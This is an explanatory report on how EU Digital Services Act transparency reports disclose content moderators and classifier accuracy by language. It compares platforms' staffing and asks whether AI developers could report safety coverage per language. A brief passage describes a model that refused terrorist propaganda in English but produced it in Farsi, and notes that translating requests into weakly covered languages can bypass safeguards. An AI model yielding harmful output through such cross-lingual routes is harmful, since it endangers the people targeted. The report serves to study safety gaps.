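# What platform moderation disclosures by language reveal about AI safety coverage

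## Why safety protection can differ by language

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online intermediaries, places extra duties on the largest services. The European Commission designates a service as a very large online platform (VLOP) when it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every six months, a VLOP must publish a transparency report on its content moderation, including the number of moderators (the people who review posts and decide whether they may stay) for each official EU language. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists three moderators for Estonian, who cover both Facebook and Instagram. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had six for Estonian in the first half of 2024 and none for Maltese or Irish.

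Estonians also type questions into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These products run on general-purpose models. A single model can draft letters, write software or explain a diagnosis, and companies build it into many products. Platforms must now say how many of their moderators read Estonian. This raises the questions of whether AI developers must say how well their models' safeguards work in Estonian, and how a regulator could check the answer. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposed regular reporting for such models and took the DSA's platform reports as a precedent. Whether the precedent fits depends on how each kind of protection works and how language affects it.

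### How platforms moderate content

A post reaches a platform's moderation system when a user reports it or software flags it. Meta uses three main kinds of software. Rate limits stop accounts that act at the speed of a bot. Matching tools find copies of text, images and videos that Meta has already judged to break its rules. Classifiers estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. Depending on the estimate, the system removes the post, shows it to fewer people, leaves it alone or sends it to a moderator. The most severe and fastest-spreading cases are reviewed first.

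In the first half of 2025, Meta removed about 23.8 million pieces of Facebook content in the EU, excluding advertising and Marketplace listings. Of these removals, 19.3 million were automated. Users filed some 2.25 million complaints about such removals, and Meta restored about 786,000 items. A user who loses an appeal may be able to take the case to an out-of-court dispute body or to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear final appeals.

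Much of this work, such as recognizing copied videos, needs no language skills. Meta has around 4,600 "language agnostic" reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity. The three Estonian reviewers matter for threats, harassment, hate speech and other content that can't be judged without understanding the words.

Language matters even before anyone reports a post, because users have to know the rules. In *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance*, Leung found that Facebook's public rules were available in 97 languages in 2025, while people post in roughly 160. Pashto and Dari, the official languages of Afghanistan, were not among the 97. Meta's automated tools could detect hate speech in only about 30 languages.

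A classifier's precision is the share of flagged items that truly break a rule, and its recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it flags. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured both on Twitter, now X. They sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, had trained native speakers label them, and ran leading classifiers on them. No cut-off score for flagging tweets gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. The classifiers performed particularly poorly in non-European languages. They also did worse in English than in several other European languages, despite the large amount of English data.

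The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so software can rank posts and people can review those with the highest scores. Protection then depends on how many moderators can read those posts. When Tonneau and colleagues simulated this process, roughly 1,000 moderators greatly reduced users' exposure to hate in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable effect, because both the volume of posts and the quality of detection differed. The simulation assumed slower review than platforms probably use, so the absolute numbers are likely too high. The ratio is more useful because it shows that languages can need different numbers of moderators for the same level of protection.

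A post also has to reach a moderator who understands it. In December 2023 a Facebook user in Nigeria posted a video of bystanders questioning two bleeding men in Igbo. The men had apparently been beaten for being gay, and the English caption mocked them. The Oversight Board's *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* reports that Meta's software labelled the post as English and sent it to English-speaking reviewers. Ninety-two users reported it, two moderators found no violation, and a third agreed on appeal. The video stayed up for about five months and drew 3.6 million views, until the Board took up the case. While answering the Board's questions, Meta misidentified the language again, this time as Swahili.

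Correct routing would have had limited benefit, because Meta does not support Igbo for large-scale review and would have sent the video to reviewers who work from machine translation. Language was also only part of the problem. The English caption broke the rules by itself, and the reviewers had apparently checked the post against only one policy.

Appeals also vary by region. Leung notes that in 2023, 38% of appeals to the Board came from the United States and Canada, which have about 9% of Meta's users, and 2% came from sub-Saharan Africa. Moderation in sub-Saharan Africa may be no better despite the small share of appeals, because people who cannot read the rules or the appeal form in their own language are less likely to appeal.

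### How developers make a model safer

A general-purpose model acquires most of its abilities from an enormous body of text, most of it English. Nicholas and Bhatia's 2023 paper, *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, put the English share for some models at upwards of 90%. Such a model handles Turkish partly through English. Even if the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" never appear together in its training text, it can still connect them if it has linked each to its English counterpart. But English associations can also mislead it. In English a dove suggests peace, whereas the Basque word for dove, *uso*, is often used as a homophobic insult, so a model that carries over the English association may miss the abuse. This example illustrates, rather than measures, how a model can write a language fluently and still misjudge what is offensive in it.

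After this first stage, a model will attempt almost any request, so developers train it further on examples of good behaviour. People or other models write and rate answers, including refusals of dangerous requests, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. How well this works in a given language depends partly on which languages the examples are in and which the human raters speak. If nearly all the examples are in English, the model's behaviour in Estonian depends on how well the training generalises.

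Many developers also put filters around the model. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. As on a platform, the precision and recall of these filters can vary by language. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) tested Microsoft's chatbot Copilot with election questions and found that its moderation layer acted most often in English, and on only 28% of prompts in Dutch. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was missing data, a technical omission or a decision by Microsoft. A higher rate is not necessarily better, since some of the blocked questions may have been harmless.

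Before release, developers and outside experts try to make the model break its rules, a practice known as red teaming. They can find problems only in languages they can write and understand. Nicholas and Bhatia recount an early case in which an OpenAI model refused to write terrorist recruitment propaganda in English but wrote it in Farsi. After release, developers monitor use with software that looks for signs of abuse, and staff can investigate the accounts it flags. If the software handles Estonian badly, it will flag little in Estonian, and the developer could easily conclude that Estonian users rarely break the rules.

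### Low-resource and under-served languages

Researchers call a language high-resource when developers have plenty of digital text and labelled data in it, and low-resource when they do not. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, based on the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which stood in for unlabelled text. Class 5, the richest, held seven languages with 2.5 billion speakers, including English, Spanish, German and French. Class 0 held 2,191 languages with about a billion speakers and virtually no data. The official languages of the EU fell into different classes, with Dutch and Hungarian in class 4 and Maltese and Irish in class 2, alongside Zulu and Lao.

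The counts are from 2020, and the labels are less precise than they appear. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) criticises how researchers use "low-resourced" and proposes five levels built from eleven dimensions. Nicholas and Bhatia, for example, list Vietnamese among the lower-resource languages, but Joshi and colleagues put it in class 4. A language with many speakers may still have little data. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) classes Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua as low-resource, although each has millions of speakers.

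An under-served language is one whose speakers get less protection than their number or activity would warrant, whatever the cause. Tens of millions of people speak Igbo, for example, but Meta told the Oversight Board that it did not support large-scale review in the language because demand was low. Scarce data is a common cause of poor service, but a shortage of reviewers can also cause it, and more training data would not fix that. Spanish is in the richest class for data, yet in the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, Twitter's reported staffing left Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated".

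Lists of languages also miss people who mix them. Speakers in multilingual societies often switch language mid-sentence or write one language in the script of another. Most safety evaluations leave out such text, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The Nigerian video, which had an English caption and Igbo speech, was a simple example of this problem.

### Inputs, activity and outcomes

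Language-level safety coverage means the staff, data, testing and measured results that protect the users of one language. A company can disclose its inputs, such as staff and training data; its activity, such as cases reviewed or tests run; or its outcomes, meaning how much harm gets through and how much harmless content gets blocked. Outcomes matter most to users and are the hardest to measure.

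Meta's count of three Estonian reviewers measures input, and its figure of 23.8 million removals, given only for the EU as a whole, measures activity. Its closest measure of outcomes by language is the automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions on content that it later reversed. This was 6.4% for Estonian and 18.5% for German. Taken as error rates, these figures would mean that Meta's software made mistakes about a third as often in Estonian as in German, which has 635 reviewers. That is possible, but Estonians may instead appeal less often, or reviewers may catch fewer of the mistakes. The rate also excludes harmful posts on which the software took no action, and Meta itself calls it only "directionally approximate". Still, few platforms publish this much. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found accuracy figures by language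 only for Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X.

Measuring the harm a platform misses requires a sample that its own system did not select. Tonneau and colleagues rechecked their labelled tweets after five months and found 80% of the hateful ones still online. Removal did not vary detectably with language, although the sample could reveal only large differences. By contrast, their simulation, based on staffing and detection, had implied wide gaps between languages. Data on staffing and detection can show what protection a company could provide, but whether users received it has to be measured separately.

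The same categories apply to models. The amount of Estonian text in the training data and the number of Estonian-speaking testers are inputs. The number of test prompts run in Estonian is activity. Outcomes include the violation rate, which is the share of test prompts to which the model gives an answer its rules forbid, and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. A regulator would need both, because a model that refused everything in Estonian would have a violation rate of zero.

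### Where the comparison is weak

A platform can better protect Estonian speakers by hiring more moderators who read Estonian. An AI developer has no equivalent team. It uses one model for every language, and because the model links languages internally, safety training in English may carry over to Estonian without any Estonian examples. No person reviews each answer, so a count of staff by language would reveal much less about a chatbot's safety than about Facebook's.

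Chatbot conversations also have no bystanders to report harmful answers. Ninety-two people reported the Nigerian video, but someone who persuades a model to help with a crime has no reason to report the answer. A weakness in one language also endangers people who don't speak it, since anyone can use a translation tool to write a request in that language.

Platforms, though, are becoming more like AI developers. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, with no human review. It also reported that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 during 2026. Meta has outlined plans to replace moderators with AI. Platforms used to build a separate classifier for each language and each type of harm, but many now adapt one multilingual model to the whole task. In 2021 Meta claimed that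 its model XLM-R could detect harmful content in over 100 languages.

Both industries therefore rely on protection learned mainly in some languages carrying over to the rest. A regulator would have little reason to ask for separate figures if it carried over completely, because a good result in English would mean that protection was also good in Estonian. If it carries over only in part, the shortfall may differ by language, and no one can work it out from the English result.

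## What the Digital Services Act makes platforms report for each language

Article 42(2) of the Digital Services Act requires every very large online platform in the EU to report its moderation staff and the accuracy of its moderation software separately for each language. The rule refers only to platforms, not to search engines.

### The three points of Article 42(2)

Article 15 of the DSA requires all but the smallest online intermediaries to publish a transparency report at least once a year. Article 42(2) requires very large online platforms (VLOPs) to include three more items. Prighter's online copy of the law, *Article 42 Transparency reporting obligations*, has their full wording.

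Point (a) requires a VLOP to state the human resources it dedicates to content moderation for its EU service, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States". This includes the people who handle users' notices about illegal content, notices from trusted flaggers (organisations whose notices platforms must prioritise) and complaints about the platform's decisions.

Point (b) requires the platform to specify those people's qualifications and linguistic expertise, and the training and support it gives them.

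Point (c) builds on Article 15(1)(e), which requires intermediaries to describe any automated moderation, specify its purposes, give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and list the safeguards. Under point (c), a VLOP must also break down the accuracy indicators by each official language.

Article 42 sets no minimum number of moderators for any language. A platform that correctly reports zero moderators for Maltese has complied with point (a), although the DSA's separate rules on reducing risks may still require it to do more.

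### From the law to a template

Article 42 does not specify how well a moderator must know a language or which accuracy indicators a platform should use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) specifies both in a harmonised template and its instructions. The template is binding for data from 1 July 2025. It consists of spreadsheets for the numbers and free-text fields of up to 5,000 characters each.

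| Article 42(2) | Figures for the whole service | Figures for each language | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Staff | Internal moderators; external moderators; all moderators with sufficient linguistic expertise | Moderators with sufficient linguistic expertise | How the company counted its staff |
| (b) Qualifications and expertise | None beyond the staff totals | The same staff rows, which apply a minimum language level | Qualifications, training and support |
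| (c) Accuracy | Automated and other measures; accuracy, precision and recall | The same figures | What the indicators mean and how the company calculated them |

The free-text fields cover the staff as a whole. For example, a platform must describe the type, frequency and content of its training, but it does not have to say whether its Estonian-language moderators receive less training than its English-language ones.

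### How to count moderators

A moderator is internal if the provider employs them directly, and external if they work for a contractor outside the provider's corporate group. Read literally, these definitions leave out people who work for another company in the same group. The platform reports one internal and one external figure for the whole service, so readers cannot tell whether its own staff or a contractor's review posts in Estonian.

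The total is in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half the week count as one. For the language rows, the Commission asks for whole numbers but does not specify full-time equivalents. Its instructions describe adding "a moderator" to the row for each language that person knows, which suggests a count of people. If so, two half-time moderators who read only Estonian would count as 1 in the total and 2 in the Estonian row.

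A moderator counts toward a language's total only if they have at least level B2 in "Understanding" on the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, a six-level scale from A1 to C2. Understanding covers listening and reading, so a moderator need not speak or write the language. At B2, a person can follow most television news and read articles about current affairs, but may well miss slang, dialect or a coded insult. The template does not distinguish higher levels, so a platform with five native Finnish speakers reports the same number as one with five moderators at B2 in Finnish. Platforms assess the level themselves, and the Commission does not require a language certificate.

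A platform enters "0" when a row applies to it but there is nothing to count, and leaves the cell blank when the row does not apply. A VLOP with no Maltese-language moderators should therefore enter "0" for Maltese, because a blank would mean it had no duty to report the number.

A moderator who reaches B2 in several languages counts in each language's row but only once in the total. Suppose platform A employs ten full-time moderators who all read English, German and French, while platform B employs thirty, ten for each language, who each read only that language.

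| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 10 |
| German | 10 | 10 |
| French | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of the language rows | 30 | 30 |
| Total reported | 10 | 30 |

The two platforms' language rows are identical, although platform B has three times as much working time. Dividing the sum of the rows by the total gives the average number of languages per moderator, which is three for platform A and one for platform B. In a real report with 24 rows, this average would show that languages share staff, but not which languages do.

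The rows also do not record how moderators spend their time. At 40 hours a week each, platform A's staff work 400 hours. An even split would give German about 133. If managers assigned everyone to English posts all week, German would get none, but the German row would still be 10, because the instructions define the figure as the number of moderators "available" with sufficient expertise in a language.

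Adding up figures from different services can similarly count people twice. Companies file a separate report for each service, and the Estonian rows of Meta's Facebook and Instagram reports count the same three people.

### How to count automated decisions

For each official language, a VLOP reports how many moderation measures its software took alone and how many involved a person. Measures include removing a post, showing it to fewer people and suspending an account. The platform also reports the software's precision, recall and accuracy, each as a number between 0 and 1. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. Platforms must use separate rows for separate moderation systems, such as two classifiers, and explain their choice of indicators.

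The Commission names these rates but gives no formulas or method for collecting the data. This matters most for recall. The instructions refer to recall "for automatically removed content", but calculating it also requires a sample of the posts that the software left up. Platforms must describe their method but can choose the sample, so two platforms could both report a recall of 0.9 for Polish based on very different tests.

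For small languages, precision may be impossible to calculate. If a platform's software removed nothing in Irish, for example, there are no removals to judge. Entering "0" would wrongly suggest that every removal was a mistake. The instructions contain no specific rule for this case, but a careful platform would explain the gap in the column for contextual information.

Posts in more than one language have their own rule. If an order from a public authority or a user's notice specifies a language, the platform uses that one. Otherwise it uses the predominant language of the part that breaks the rules. The Commission's example is a video with German speech and English subtitles:

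- If the speech breaks the rules, the video counts as German.
- If the subtitles do, it counts as English.
- If both do equally, it counts once in each language.
- If only the images do, it stays out of the accuracy figures by language.

Some items therefore appear in two rows and others in none, and the rows may not add up to the total for the service. The rule also covers only languages that have a row. A video like the Nigerian one, with an English caption and Igbo speech, would count as English if the problem were in the caption, but would appear under no language if the problem were only in the speech.

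### What the template omits

The template has rows for the EU's 24 official languages. Arabic, Turkish, Russian and Catalan have none, although each has millions of speakers in the EU. Official status within a member state does not guarantee a row, since Turkish is an official language of Cyprus and Catalan is official in several Spanish regions. The Commission encourages companies to add further breakdowns, but a platform does not have to report its staffing for Arabic.

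Platforms also do not have to report how much content users post in each language, so nobody can calculate moderators per million posts. The nearest substitute is the average number of monthly users in each member state, but countries and languages do not match. A Belgian user, for example, may write in Dutch, French or German. The user figures can also be implausible. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* found that, in the first harmonised reports, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

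The reports also omit workload by language. Platforms report the median time to act on notices and to decide complaints, but only for the service as a whole. If most notices are in widely spoken languages, that median could stay low even if platforms took weeks to act on notices in Estonian.

In one of the free-text fields, platforms must give a measure of users' exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, such as that content's share of all views. This comes closer to measuring outcomes, but the Commission requires it only for the service as a whole.

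### The reporting calendar

The first VLOP reports came out in October and November 2023, according to the list in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. At that time, each service's six-month reporting cycle depended on when the Commission had designated it, so reports covered different months. Companies also chose their own layouts and categories. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, compared reports that Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube published between December 2024 and April 2025. All four contained a table of moderators by language, but they varied considerably in completeness. Meta's report with the three Estonian moderators covers the first half of 2025, when companies could still choose their own format.

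All VLOPs now report on the same half-years, January to June and July to December, and have two months after each to publish. The first harmonised reports appeared in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. The second round followed in August 2026, so researchers can for the first time compare a platform's language figures between half-years under the same definitions. The third round is due by the end of February 2027.

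Companies must keep each report public for at least five years. If they correct old figures, they must mark the new version, explain the changes and leave the earlier version online. These rules help readers check whether a platform revised a staffing figure after publishing it. However, the Commission warns in its list that not all services keep their previous reports online.

### Who can check a report

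Anyone can download the spreadsheets, look for gaps or contradictions, and compare them with the DSA Transparency Database, where platforms file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. The eight largest social media platforms filed about 630 million statements for the second half of 2025. The European Commission pointed out in its announcement of the first harmonised round, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), that the content categories in the two sources now match, so researchers can check one against the other.

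This check has been much weaker for languages. When *Automated Transparency* (2024) analysed an early set of statements, the content-language field was optional and only about half of the records had an entry. All of those came from Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com, none of which is a social network. *Trading nuance for scale?* lists the lack of a duty to report the language of moderated content as one of the DSA's blind spots.

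Auditors can see more than the public. Article 37 of the DSA requires an independent audit of every VLOP at least once a year, and the platform selects and pays the auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives auditors access to the platform's data, systems and staff. They must assess whether the information the platform had to publish is free from material errors or omissions that could make it misleading. An auditor could compare the Estonian row with personnel records. Verifying recall in Estonian would take more work, because someone who reads the language would have to label a sample of posts.

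The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion on the service's legal duties negative. Google reported that its five services had met 331 of 352 obligations in the second year of audits, but any service that failed even one still had to receive a negative opinion. Readers can therefore learn little about the language figures from the overall opinion and have to look up the conclusion on Article 42(2).

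Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, compiled the results of the first round of audits, in 2024. Of the 17 platforms subject to Article 42(2), nine complied fully, five complied partly and two did not comply. The auditor of the remaining platform, LinkedIn, could not reach a conclusion because the company had no documented list of the steps it took to produce its figures.

Several of the failures concerned languages. Booking.com omitted accuracy rates for five official languages. Amazon organised its figures by store instead of by language. Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube lacked the required accuracy figures by language. Meta also admitted miscalculating its moderator numbers in two successive reports. X "declined to engage in a live discussion" with its auditor about its moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise.

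These audits found real gaps, even though the platforms paid for them. Zornetta objects that platforms could largely set the standards they were audited against. The template has since reduced that freedom for staff counts by fixing the B2 threshold and the counting rules, but platforms can still choose how they measure accuracy. KPMG, one of the auditing firms, found that transparency reporting was still a recurring difficulty in the second round of audits, which also predates the harmonised reports.

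Another weakness is that platforms choose their own auditors, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report, and X then hired a different firm. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) finds the change noteworthy, but the sequence does not prove that X switched because of the criticism.

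### What a false or incomplete report can cost

Under the Commission's instructions, a report is incomplete if it omits any part of the template "without a specific and objective reason". Article 74 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 74 Fines*, allows the Commission to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it infringes the DSA intentionally or through negligence, for example by publishing false staffing figures in breach of Article 42. The Commission must consider the gravity, duration and recurrence of the infringement, so a wrong number in one row would be unlikely to bring a fine close to the maximum.

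A separate limit of 1% applies to fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from the Commission. A public report is not such a reply, but it can lead to a request, whether it is faulty or accurate. X's report of spring 2024 showed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% since the previous report and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to 7. The European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024) records that on 8 May 2024 the Commission gave X nine days to hand over detailed information and internal documents about its moderation resources. A misleading answer would have exposed X to a fine of up to 1%.

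Few requests for information under the DSA have led to fines. In its review of the second audit round, KPMG counted 58 requests, of which 15 had led to investigations and one to a fine.

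## What the moderator counts show

When X published its first DSA report in autumn 2023, it had 2,294 moderators. The Daily Dot reported that fewer than 10% of them mainly spoke a language other than English. X listed 81 for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish and 2 for Italian. Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) also reports 41 for Portuguese and 1 for Dutch. X said in later reports that its moderators handle reports from around the world, so the Spanish speakers presumably covered Latin America as well as Spain.

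### X's cuts in 2024

Over the next year, X cut its moderation staff by 44%. The table gives the number of moderators by primary language in X's first three reports.

| | Autumn 2023 | April 2024, as corrected | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moderators | 2,294 | 1,726 | 1,275 |
| English | over 2,000 | 1,535 | 1,117 |
| German | 81 | 59 | 69 |
| French | 52 | 52 | 67 |
| Spanish | 20 | 29 | 15 |
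| Portuguese | 41 | 16 | 5 |
| Italian | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dutch | 1 | 0 | none listed |

Between its second and third reports, X lost 451 moderators, 418 of them in English. It gained moderators in French and German but lost about half of those in Spanish and more than two-thirds of those in Portuguese.

X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024), the second of the three, also listed 27 moderators for Arabic. In the third, the seven primary languages account for all 1,275 moderators, which leaves none for Arabic. X may have let those moderators go or counted them under another language.

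The April 2024 figures are a correction. On 31 May, three weeks after the European Commission's request for information, X replaced both the total and the language table. The new total implies a cut of about 25% instead of almost 20%. Euronews had reported that the original version included Dutch and dropped Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish. The corrected version lists no moderators for Dutch or Croatian, two for Bulgarian, and one each for Latvian and Polish. This raises the number of EU languages covered from seven to nine. When a language has only one moderator, a single resignation or clerical error can change whether X reports any coverage of it.

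In its October 2024 report, X added a list of "secondary" languages, with 71 people for German and 41 for Spanish. X notes that these people are not separate from those on the primary list. Every language on both lists has at least as many people on the secondary list, so that list may include everyone on the primary one. In that case, X had 71 moderators for German, but if the lists overlap less, it could have had as many as 140. Either way, 12 of the 24 official EU languages had no moderators, including Dutch, Swedish and Romanian. X reported 8.4 million monthly users in the Netherlands at the time.

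Several organisations used the early reports to compare platforms. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) examined the first round, and Denmark's Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy compared moderators' language skills on eight social media platforms. According to a post by ilumium that quotes an analysis by the campaign group Global Witness, X had no moderators for Czech, Danish, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Hungarian, Irish, Lithuanian, Maltese, Romanian, Slovak, Slovenian or Swedish. The EU has 24 official languages, so these 13 gaps match the Commission's count of 11 covered languages in the first report.

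### Four companies in late 2024

INACH collected the language tables that Meta, TikTok and YouTube published for the second half of 2024. The table below shows their figures for eight languages beside X's primary-language figures from October 2024. Meta's numbers cover Facebook and Instagram together.

| | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 | 1,117 |
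| German | 470 | 532 | 250 | 69 |
| French | 630 | 509 | 276 | 67 |
| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 | 15 |
| Italian | 427 | 290 | 175 | 1 |
| Polish | 112 | 146 | 230 | none listed |
| Bulgarian | 55 | 38 | 22 | 1 |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 | none listed |

These counts are about two years old and predate the harmonised template, so each company used its own definitions. Comparisons between companies are therefore less reliable than comparisons between languages within one company. Even so, X stands out, with one moderator for Italian when Meta, TikTok and YouTube each had well over 100.

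Some of the larger numbers are misleading too. INACH points out that people outside the EU also use English, Spanish and Portuguese, which would explain why Meta had 3,110 reviewers for Spanish and 2,088 for Portuguese, but not why it had only 212 for English, fewer than for Italian. Perhaps many of Meta's English-speaking reviewers handle material that it classes as needing no language skills.

Meta listed one reviewer for Maltese, and TikTok's and YouTube's tables had no row for the language. TikTok had earlier said that its staff covered at least one official language of every member state. That can be true even if none of the staff spoke Maltese or Irish, because English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland.

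The small counts change quickly. Between the first and second halves of 2024, TikTok went from 6 to 17 Estonian-language moderators and from 8 to 29 Croatian-language moderators. The original eight Croatian-language moderators also reviewed Serbian posts (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). At Meta, the number of moderators for Estonian fell from 6 to 3 in the following half-year, while the number for German rose from 470 to 635.

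TikTok's reported total also fell, from 6,354 moderators in the first half of 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. Part of the drop may come from the new counting rules, which count the total in full-time equivalents. Under those same rules, the total rose by 64 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

### Moderators per post

A count of moderators means little unless we know how much content they have to cover. Platforms don't publish content volume by language, so *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), another study led by Tonneau, estimated it. The study took moderator counts from reports that LinkedIn, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. It averaged each company's counts across its reports and treated any official EU language without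 a reported moderator as having none.

The researchers measured content on X using 375 million tweets, a full day's worth from September 2022, and content on YouTube using a random sample of about 26,000 videos. They used software to identify the language of each item. Its mistakes matter most for small languages. If it mislabels even a tiny share of English tweets as Bulgarian, the estimate for Bulgarian can double. The researchers therefore had native speakers check a sample and used the results to convert the software's confidence scores into realistic probabilities. They also repeated the calculation on 1,000 random redraws of the data to see how much the results depended on chance.

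They could then compare each language with English:

*relative allocation = (moderators for the language ÷ posts in it) ÷ (moderators for English ÷ posts in English)*

On X, Portuguese had 9% as many moderators per post as English, and Spanish and Arabic each had 7%. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* gives the English baseline as 27 moderators per million daily posts, which would mean about two per million for Spanish and Arabic. Of the languages X covered, only German and Bulgarian had more moderators per post than English.

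Raw moderator counts mislead because they ignore how much is posted in each language. X had similar numbers of moderators for Italian and Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts in Italian, so Bulgarian had about 78 times as many moderators per post.

The Media Leader also reports that one moderator handled an average of 92,000 Bulgarian tweets a day. That is about 11 moderators per million tweets, compared with 27 for English, yet the ranking places Bulgarian above English. At least one of these figures must use a different basis from the ranking. The gap between Italian and Bulgarian does not depend on these figures.

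On YouTube, by contrast, the raw counts understate how well most EU languages were covered relative to English. YouTube had 4,187 moderators for English and 250 for German in late 2024, but English makes up so much of what people upload that most of the EU languages it covered, including German, had more moderators relative to their content. Spanish and Portuguese were the exceptions. Averaged over Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, the number of moderators relative to content was 55% of the English level, compared with 7.5% on X.

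These estimates have two weaknesses. The tweets date from before Elon Musk bought Twitter and the moderator counts from one to two years later, so the mix of languages may have changed in between. The YouTube sample is large enough for German or Spanish but less reliable for languages with few videos. If 0.1% of videos were in Estonian, the sample would contain about 26 of them, and chance could easily make the estimate wrong by a third. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between English and Spanish on X.

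### Users without a moderator

The same study estimated that X had no moderator for the national language of about 16 million of its EU users (14%). The figures were 8 million (16%) for LinkedIn and 7 million (7%) for Snapchat. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had moderators for nearly every official language.

The percentages are more reliable than the millions. If 16 million is 14% of X's users, X has about 114 million in the EU. That is close to the sum of X's country figures, but according to the April 2024 report, this sum counts some logged-out visitors in more than one country. In that report the sum was 109.2 million, while X put the actual EU total at 66.1 million. The 16 million probably includes people X counted more than once, and many of them never post.

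People whose national language has no moderator may also write in another language. A Dutch user who posts in English, for example, can still have the post reviewed by a moderator who understands it. *Language Disparities* found that the languages X left uncovered made up an average of 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official. That share is a better guide to the size of the gap than the number of users, although someone who writes only in English may still receive abuse in Dutch.

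User numbers are also a poor substitute for post counts when comparing languages. In October 2024 X reported 5.5 million logged-in users in Italy and 450,000 in Bulgaria, a ratio of about 12 to 1, whereas the ratio for tweets was 78 to 1. The user figures in the harmonised reports are no more reliable. As *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* notes, Google complained that the Commission had given no precise guidance on how to count users.

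### Hiring by demand

X says it analysed which languages were most common in the reports its moderators review, and hired people who speak them. If so, languages with more reports should have more staff. The April 2024 report allows a rough check, because it also gives the number of notices of illegal content from each country between 21 October 2023 and 31 March 2024.

| Country and language | Notices | Moderators | Notices per moderator |
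|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, German | 83,539 | 59 | 1,400 |
| France, French | 50,730 | 52 | 980 |
| Spain, Spanish | 24,437 | 29 | 840 |
| Poland, Polish | 9,312 | 1 | 9,300 |
| Netherlands, Dutch | 7,860 | 0 | no moderator |
| Italy, Italian | 7,805 | 2 | 3,900 |
| Bulgaria, Bulgarian | 444 | 2 | 220 |
| Latvia, Latvian | 389 | 1 | 390 |

Demand explains why X had dozens of moderators for German and French, but it doesn't explain the sizes of the smaller teams. X received 20 times as many notices from the Netherlands as from Latvia, yet it had one moderator who spoke Latvian and none who spoke Dutch. Some Dutch users no doubt reported posts in English, and moderators review more than notices of illegal content, but demand could still explain these numbers only if reporting patterns were unusual.

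Spanish looks better staffed than German in this table, although it did far worse in the comparison by posts. The table counts only notices from Spain, but the same moderators also serve Latin America. Dividing a platform's worldwide staff by its European workload makes Spanish and Portuguese look better protected than they are.

*Language Disparities* suggests other influences on hiring, The Media Leader reports. A platform may want at least one moderator for each language, which would favour small languages such as Bulgarian. Richer countries bring in more advertising revenue but also have higher wages. Regulators press harder in some markets than in others, and some languages may have more harmful content. Nobody outside the companies can separate these factors using the published counts.

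### Automation in place of people

When X cut its moderators in 2024, it told Euronews that automated tools were more effective than human staff and that it had hired more people to disrupt threats. TikTok also moderates content automatically by default.

X's figures for October 2023 to March 2024 give this argument some support. Software carried out 95% of the 11.6 million account suspensions. Nearly all of those were for spam and platform manipulation, which software can often detect from an account's behaviour without understanding its posts. X also relied heavily on software to limit the reach of hateful posts, but seldom to delete them. Software applied 92% of the labels that reduced their reach, while people made 97% of removals for hateful conduct and 64% of all removals.

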